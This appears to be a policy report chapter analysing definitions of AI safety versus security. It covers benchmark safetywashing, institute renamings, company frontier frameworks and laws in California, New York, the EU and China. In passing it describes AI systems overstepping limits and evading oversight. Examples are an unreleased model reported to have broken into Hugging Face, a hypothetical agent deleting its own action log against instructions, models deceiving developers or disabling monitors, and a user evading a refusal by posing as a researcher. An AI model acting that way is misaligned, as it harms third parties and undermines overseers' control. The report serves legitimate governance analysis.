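### Safetywashing

People who agree on what safety means still need a way to measure it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing, whether or not it is deliberate.

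To check, they took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%.

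| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
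| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For example, the models that knew the most about ethics were usually the ones that knew the most overall. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The increase in dangerous knowledge is evidence against Ng's comparison with laptops, because it came with the model's general capability and did not depend on any application.

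Ren and colleagues want researchers to report these correlations and to reserve the name "AI safety" for goals that they can separate from general progress in capability. This makes sense as a rule for choosing research projects, since developers will improve capability anyway, but it works badly as a definition of a safe system. When the benefits office in the earlier example received a stronger model, fewer claimants went without medicine, so a gain in capability made people safer.

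The finding also makes the objection to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad concept harder to answer. If AI safety includes any research that aims to reduce harm, a company can count work on its model's accuracy as safety research by saying that the aim is to reduce harmful mistakes. Their reply to the charge that the concept is trivial excludes questions about legitimacy and justice, but it does not obviously exclude ordinary product development.

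Those percentages are out of date because they come from models that were current in 2024. In July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* repeated the exercise for benchmarks of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and results on misalignment was −0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the panel grew to 40 models. Among models from the same organization, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Models from different organizations also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Developers' choices therefore seem to affect safety, and a capability score alone is a poor guide to how safely an agent will behave.

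Other reviews found that the benchmarks have problems besides capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 of them. They define AI safety much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do, as work to prevent or mitigate harm from AI, but judge the benchmarks by the standards of safety engineering. Researchers can thus use the harm-based definition to decide what the field covers and safety engineering to decide how to do the work.

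Most of the benchmarks did badly by engineering standards. About 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates, so a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas could each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels. Since risk combines probability with severity, a pass rate alone does not measure risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that benchmarks for agents rarely weight failures by severity.

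Pass rates are not probabilities of harm either, because they ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. The formula therefore gives about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. The correction does not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than six insults. It also needs data on real use, which a developer may not have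 before release. *Between Rigor and Reality* similarly concludes that safety benchmarks best serve real needs as part of evaluating deployed systems.

### Cooperation without agreement

People may have been able to work together without settling any of this because safety is what Wang calls a "boundary object", a term that each community reads in its own way. He contrasts the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats safety as keeping risk acceptable under normal operating conditions, with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that treats it as preventing mass casualties or huge financial losses.

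Wang's example of cooperation is American export controls on advanced chips. Some officials wanted the controls in order to compete with China, while people worried about catastrophe could support them as a way to slow the spread of the most capable models. The term "safety" let both groups back one policy. Wang thinks it also hid a disagreement they should have discussed, since growing hostility between the two countries might raise the risk of catastrophe as much as the controls reduce it.

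International cooperation gives his account some support. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found no global consensus on what AI safety means and said national definitions reflected different political values. Governments had nevertheless just announced an international network of AI safety institutes, though Chatham House said such efforts still had a long way to go, even among like-minded democracies.

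The account describes how people use the word "safety", not how they should use it. It also suggests where governments will find it hard to cooperate. Two governments can join the same network while one worries about biased welfare decisions and the other about biological weapons, but they cannot agree on a common test for new models until they decide which of these risks it should measure.

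## Why safety institutes were renamed and how safety differs from security, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the international network of such institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too. The British and American institutes both continued to test frontier models. Outsiders had to judge whether the governments had changed their views of the risks or only their terminology.

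### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse, which the previous British government had treated as a matter of safety at the Bletchley Park summit fifteen months earlier.

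Bias was the main subject Kyle removed from the institute's work. In 2023 ministers had planned for the institute to examine biased outputs, but Kyle wrote that it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He left those to other programs in his department and also mentioned its AI assurance work, meant to ensure that Britain adopts AI "safely and responsibly across the economy". He therefore kept "safely" for everyday uses of AI, much as trustworthy AI lists use the word, and used "security" for the most serious dangers. He did not say he meant to separate the two senses, but they are easier to tell apart in his letter than in the Bletchley Declaration.

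Other work continued or grew. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

Loss of control also remained a concern, although it seems out of place beside fraud and cyberattacks. Kyle ended his letter by citing a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from malicious people and also "from the models themselves". He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them as it put AI into its economy and critical infrastructure.

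Some people read the new name more narrowly than Kyle did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as now dedicated to countering "AI cyber threats", which leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The magazine's readers work in computer security, and that is usually what they mean by "security". Kyle was speaking at a conference on defense and foreign policy, and he meant something closer to national security.

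The AI Now Institute, an American research organization often critical of the AI industry, worried about what the word "security" would be used to excuse. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She welcomed the possibility that the partnership might investigate the risks of those uses, such as adversaries extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear models for defense work before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to stay out of industry partnerships.

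Kyle's letter supports only part of this. He wrote that the laboratory helps assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, which is different from approving a model for the battlefield. Khlaaf's worry about independence is better supported, because Kyle announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic along with the new name. Infosecurity Magazine describes the deal as about public services and scientific discovery, but a government that wants a company's help with public services may find it awkward to publish bad news about that company's models.

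### The United States drops "safety"

The Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* describes this as "pivoting away from 'safety'".

In a second renaming, on May 29, 2026, NIST changed the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. The group had brought together more than 280 organizations to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. NIST explained this change at greater length than the first, saying the new name reflected wider goals, centered on measurement, innovation and adoption, and including the promotion of American AI. Its announcement used the word "safety" only in the consortium's old name.

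The consortium's six task groups still deal with some familiar dangers. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the earlier consortium. Another group, whose name begins with "Bias Effects", will work with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks. The White House told NIST in 2025 to remove misinformation from its risk management framework, but NIST presents misinformation here as a defect that would stop intelligence analysts from relying on a language model. A third group is drafting standards for testing whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. This is closer to what "safety" means in trustworthy AI lists than to what it means in frontier AI safety.

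For frontier models, the administration has preferred the word "security". The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". Trump assigned the work in that section to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others.

The renamed center kept doing what many people would call safety testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as a unit that evaluates advanced models "for safety and capabilities" and helps test frontier systems before deployment. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited by Reuters.

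### "Super intelligence"

By then the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST now abbreviates as CAISSI. The words "Super Intelligence" come from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29.

Under this order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the change applies to letters, press statements, websites and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts and grants. The White House objected that the old name makes the technology sound like a mere copy of human thinking. In a poll of his social media followers that drew more than 50,000 votes, Trump had offered "superior intelligence" as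 the alternative, and 65% chose "super intelligence".

The order gives the new name "super intelligence" to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the definition quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so the hospital's dosing program and a spam filter both qualify.

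But "superintelligence" was already a "term of art" (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). Bostrom and many later researchers have used it for AI that far exceeds human ability. Some experts consider the official term "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

Spelling helps a little to distinguish the industry's term from Trump's. Giella notes that the industry usually writes one word, while Trump writes two capitalized ones. But NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency updated the day after the order, uses the lowercase "super intelligence", and all three spellings sound the same in a speech.

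Agencies have complied unevenly. The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. NASA's May 2024 explainer is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed still have "AI" in their descriptions, according to Giella.

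This makes "safety" ambiguous in another way. "Safe super intelligence" could now mean a dosing program that does not poison patients, or a machine that is more capable than any person but that people can still control. In a bulletin of November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft report with a glossary on "the security of SI systems". The report classifies attacks on machine learning, though someone who knows the older meaning of the term might expect a plan for containing superhuman machines. Two weeks later CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model, and testers can measure it in models that fall far short of superintelligence.

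An official could also make the opposite mistake with Senator Bernie Sanders's call for Congress to ban superintelligence. The order's definition of the word includes spam filters, so an official who applied it would think Sanders wanted to outlaw them. Trump seems to switch between the two meanings. Giella quotes him as saying of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super", which makes sense only if the word describes how capable a system is.

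Other politicians have refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old one. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models near or beyond "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until November 28, 60 days after the order, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the law.

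### Three ways to separate safety from security

Neither government explained how safety differs from security. People who write about AI distinguish the two in at least three ways: by whether someone intends the harm, by what needs protection, and by whose standard a system has to meet.

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this test to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, classing accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Suppose Alice sends the numbers 4, 7 and 2, followed by their sum, 13. If noise on the line turns the 7 into a 1, Bob adds up the numbers, gets 7 instead of 13, and knows that something went wrong. But an attacker, Eve, can change the 7 to a 1 and the sum to 7 without Bob noticing. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a check that only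 someone with their secret key can compute. A precaution that works against accidents can be useless against someone who adapts to it.

Lin and colleagues also define security by what it protects, as a system's resilience to attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They define safety as the system not causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. This suggests a second distinction, which ignores intent: safety covers harm that the system does to the world, and security covers harm done to the system. The *International AI Safety Report* drew roughly this distinction in January 2025. According to Lin and colleagues, it used "security" for resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks, and counted malicious use under safety. The British government supported that report, and a month later Kyle cited malicious use as his reason for choosing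 the word "security".

Singhal instead compares the standards that safety and security have to meet. Safety is measured against the risk that society tolerates, while security is measured against a policy that the system's owner writes, often for one component. Safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change. Singhal sees no such stopping point for security work against an adversary who keeps adapting.

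Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1 dangerous request in 1,000. An engineer might accept that failure rate for the safeguards on a pressure vessel, because demands on them are rare and roughly random. But a person who wants a weapon can make 1,000 requests. If each request has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The actual chance is probably higher, because the person can learn from each refusal.

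### Five cases

The table applies the three tests to five cases. The third case involves a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

| Case | By intent | By what needs protection | By standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car fails to see a pedestrian in a sudden downpour | Safety: nobody meant to hurt her | Safety: she needs protection from the car | Safety: the issue is whether society tolerates this level of risk |
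| An attacker poisons the training data of a program that reads X-rays | Security: the act is deliberate | Security for the data, and safety for patients who get a wrong diagnosis | Security: he broke the rules on who may change the data |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security: the act is deliberate | Security for the weights, and safety if he then uses the model to hurt people | Security: he broke the rules on access |
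| A user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon | Security: he means harm | Safety: his victims need protection, and the chatbot is unharmed | Security if the developer's rules forbid an answer, safety if the issue is the risk to the public |
| An AI agent deletes a log of its actions, against its developer's instructions | Safety, unless the agent counts as an attacker | Both: the log needs protection from the agent, and the public may too | Security: it broke the developer's rules, even if nobody is hurt |

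The tests give the same result for the car and mostly the same result for the poisoned data and the stolen weights, though the last two can lead to a safety problem later. How serious that problem is depends on the system. If someone steals a chess program, security has failed completely, but the public is in no more danger.

Comparing standards differs from the other two tests because both standards can apply to the same event. After the attack on the X-ray program, the hospital's computer staff would ask how the attacker got in and how to keep him out, while its doctors would ask how many tumors the program now misses and whether that is acceptable. Good answers to the staff's questions would not settle the doctors' questions, or vice versa.

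For the user who wants a weapon, classifying the problem by intent and classifying it by what is being protected give opposite answers. If the chatbot has no safeguards and answers when he asks, he means harm but hasn't attacked anything or broken a technical barrier. If it refuses and he gets the same answer by pretending to be a vaccine researcher, he has defeated a safeguard, which Lin and colleagues would call a breach of security. His purpose and possible victims are the same in both cases, so it would be strange to call only the second one a security problem.

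Lin and colleagues do not fully settle the matter either. For chatbots, they list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, and preventing deliberate misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code under security. They conclude that misuse often lies where the two meet. A company that divides the work between two teams could easily miss some of that misuse. Its security team might look only for tricks that defeat the safeguards, and so miss a model that helps with a weapon when asked directly. Its safety team might miss the same problem if it tests only with well-meaning users, because they wouldn't ask for that help.

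The agent that deletes its log is even harder to classify, because it is unclear whether anyone intended anything. Perhaps its developer told it to make some software run faster, and logging slowed the software down. Nobody wanted the log gone, so judged by intent, the deletion is an accident. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned goals the same way, even those that threaten human existence. Under the developer's policy, however, the deletion is a breach. Singhal points out that behavior is "rogue" only relative to such a policy. If the developer had allowed the agent to remove anything slow, the same deletion would have been ordinary work.

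In the example of Alice's message, a simple sum fails against Eve because she adapts to it, and her malice matters only because it makes her try. A capable agent that keeps trying to finish its task may also find a way around a simple obstacle, whether or not it has anything like an intention. Its developer would therefore be wise to use security tools, such as restricted access and a log stored where the agent cannot reach it, even if the problem began as an accident in training. This is a fair reason for an institute with "security" in its name to study loss of control.

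Engineers in other fields often combine the two approaches. Singhal cites a method by William Young and Leveson that starts with the losses people consider unacceptable and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. For a frontier model, such an analysis could start with a mass poisoning and consider theft, misuse and an agent acting against its instructions together as possible causes.

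### Do frontier frameworks deliver safety?

Many developers of frontier models publish frameworks in which they promise certain safeguards once a model's capabilities reach set thresholds. Singhal argues that these frameworks provide security and are mistakenly called safety. Developers set the thresholds themselves and judge whether their safeguards suffice. They focus on the model and its controls. Singhal says that even for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which developers describe as harms to people, they measure what the model can do and how tightly they have contained it. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its framework while customers use the model in ways that endanger the public.

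Singhal calls the underlying error the "conscience fallacy", the belief that a system is safe because its developer has installed a conscience in the model. This conscience comes from the people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers, drafted the principles it should follow and set the thresholds that determine which safeguards apply to it. When the model does something alarming, its makers may say that it went rogue, as if nobody else had been involved. Singhal wants incident reports to cover who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did.

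The model's own judgment is also limited to the information it receives. Suppose a user asks how a hospital's backup generators could fail and says that he maintains them. A hospital guard could phone the maintenance office to check, but the model cannot find out whether he works there or what he will do with the answer.

Singhal says the safeguards are necessary and can lower real risks, but do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument is about what the frameworks are by definition, not how well they work.

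Some frameworks and laws seem to contradict Singhal's description, because they define the outcome they are meant to prevent by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The description is too sweeping in these cases, because a developer that starts from deaths, which happen to people outside the model, is doing more than guarding a boundary.

Such a threshold still gives only half of what Guide 51 requires, because a number of deaths specifies the severity of the harm but not its probability. For example, two models might each be able to help someone kill 1,000 people, but the yearly chance of this happening might be 1 in 100 with one and 1 in a million with the other. Both cross the same threshold, but most people would tolerate the second far more readily. If a framework requires "sufficient" safeguards but sets no maximum probability, the developer decides how small the chance must be.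 Singhal finds the same gap in Meta's promise to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", because Meta decides what is acceptable.

Singhal's point about who decides is more convincing as a complaint than as a definition of safety. Where no rules exist, NIST's framework allows a hospital to decide for itself how many dosing errors to accept. That hospital may have a conflict of interest, but it is still doing safety work, perhaps badly. Likewise, a developer that estimated how many people its model might kill, and how likely that was, would be working on safety even if it alone chose the limit on acceptable risk. The better objection is that the people at risk have had no say in that limit.

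Developers could answer much of this criticism by publishing how likely they think a mass-casualty attack using their model is, how much their safeguards reduce that chance, and who outside the company has accepted the remaining risk. The estimates would be rough, since attackers adapt and there are few past cases to learn from. But outsiders could then dispute the size of the risk as well as whether the company had followed its own rules.

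## How company frameworks and laws define catastrophic harm, 2023 to 2026

The frameworks that Singhal criticizes mostly use the same method. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies that have one. Eight of them state conditions under which they would halt development. The frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

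### How a framework works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can identify a plausible and measurable path from the capability to harm on that scale. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without frontier AI. An explosion at a badly run factory would probably not count as net new, because such explosions happened before frontier AI existed.

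The developer then identifies which model capabilities would make the harm more likely. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process itself if connected to laboratory equipment.

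Testers can't ask novices to make real pathogens, so they measure related skills, such as whether the model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, calls these tests proxies. A weak result can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a strong one does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI also treats each result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, in case a model crosses a real threshold before the next full assessment.

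If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and add robust defenses against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. It paused work on a model called Astra after finding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step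 human direction.

During testing that summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident exposed a weakness in matching safeguards to estimated capability, since a model that developers underestimate gets too little protection. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing required.

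OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it still used the framework to classify Astra two weeks later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, the company said it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

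### How severe, and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also tie safeguards to what a model can do. The companies differ more in how they describe catastrophic harm.

| Framework | Harm it aims to prevent | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
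| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | OpenAI, advised by the same group and sometimes by outside experts |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | An internal "governance function" |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, with no figure | Anthropic, with outside review of some of its risk reports |
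| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, with no figure | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for catastrophic harm than its later Frontier Governance Framework. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's figure for deaths is at least 40 times as high, and its financial figure is at least 200 times as high. OpenAI says it wrote the later document to meet baseline legal requirements and uses the earlier one for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and handles statutory thresholds in separate documents. What either company means by a catastrophe therefore depends on the document.

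Meta's framework starts with outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Because many of the possible harms from loss of control are hard to foresee, Meta instead looks for the failure of two means of control, which are evaluating a system before deployment and monitoring it afterward. A model that learned to disable its monitors could therefore fall under the framework before it had hurt anyone.

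None of the companies publishes a maximum acceptable probability for the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI does say it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which is more than Singhal's description of the frameworks would suggest.

Google DeepMind explains more of its reasoning. It considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may decide that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one release, but if ten companies follow it, each can add little risk while the total risk to the public is large. A 2026 commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises parts of the latest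 update but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. In February 2026 it began separating what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It made this change because, it argues, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics could fairly answer that a limit is worth less if a company keeps it only when its rivals do. Anthropic also says that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which is closer to Guide 51's idea that society decides what risk is tolerable.

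### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework and follow it.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The size of the loss is only half of the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

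- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Legislators excluded some risks, including those from information that people could easily find elsewhere in a similar form.

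OpenAI's threshold is narrower in one respect, since it mentions "fatalities" while California's law also counts serious injuries. If a released pathogen killed 20 people and seriously injured 40, the toll would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI could still treat the case as severe, because it introduces that figure with "including".

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

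- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Theft of weights or loss of control counts if it injures even one person, although legislators did not define "loss of control". Most other harm counts only if it passes the catastrophic threshold. If the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, it would count only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. A model that hacked another company openly might not meet that condition.

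Singhal objects that the item on deception mentions only one human role, the person running a test, and omits whoever instructed the model or connected it to its tools. This is a fair criticism of the definition, though an investigation after a report could still identify those people.

California law defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but lets each company set the capability thresholds and safeguards in its framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as when a company doesn't follow its published framework.

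### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered some unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in 2026 they brought its main definitions into line with California's. The amendments broadened the law by lowering the threshold to more than 50 people, but it now covers fewer accidents because they removed recklessness and negligence.

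New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. It also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Two meanings in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers both senses of safety, but mostly under different names and for different things. Its rules for AI systems use the sense found in trustworthy AI lists. They define a "safety component" as a part of a product or system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

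The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or pressure equipment. The second is when it serves a purpose the Act lists, such as managing water and electricity supplies, hiring workers or deciding who gets benefits. "High-risk" therefore covers threats to rights as well as to life, much as OMB's two categories did together. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main duties for these systems, until December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products.

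A "serious incident" happens when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models follow the frontier sense of safety, using the term "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on its model. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of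 deaths. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

This definition lists "safety" alongside rights and public security. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. But the code's "Safety and Security" chapter deals only with systemic risk. Developers who sign the chapter agree to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They set their own risk tiers and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's AI Office can challenge that explanation, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show in other ways that it complies.

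OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reflects both the EU code and California's rules. It includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI does not track in its Preparedness Framework. Its definition of loss of control combines California's list of crimes with the EU code's description of people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model.

The EU Act's incident reporting rules cover both ordinary and catastrophic harm. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents as well as plan for catastrophes, and under the code they have ten days to report when their model's involvement leads to a death. A single death triggers this duty, even though it would not be considered a systemic risk.

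### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, uses *anquan* to cover biased or unreliable outputs, leaked data, attacks on AI systems, illegal content and physical accidents. The term also covers job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Singhal finds that the framework goes further than Western rules in addressing control, because it warns that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control".

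The drafters separated the questions somewhat when they proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. The first factor is close to the list sense of safety and the second to the frontier sense. A hospital's dosing program could rank high because of its setting, and a powerful research model because of its abilities. The framework could be broad because it is guidance and creates no legal duties of its own, while laws that impose fines have to define more exactly what counts.

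### Bills before the US Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

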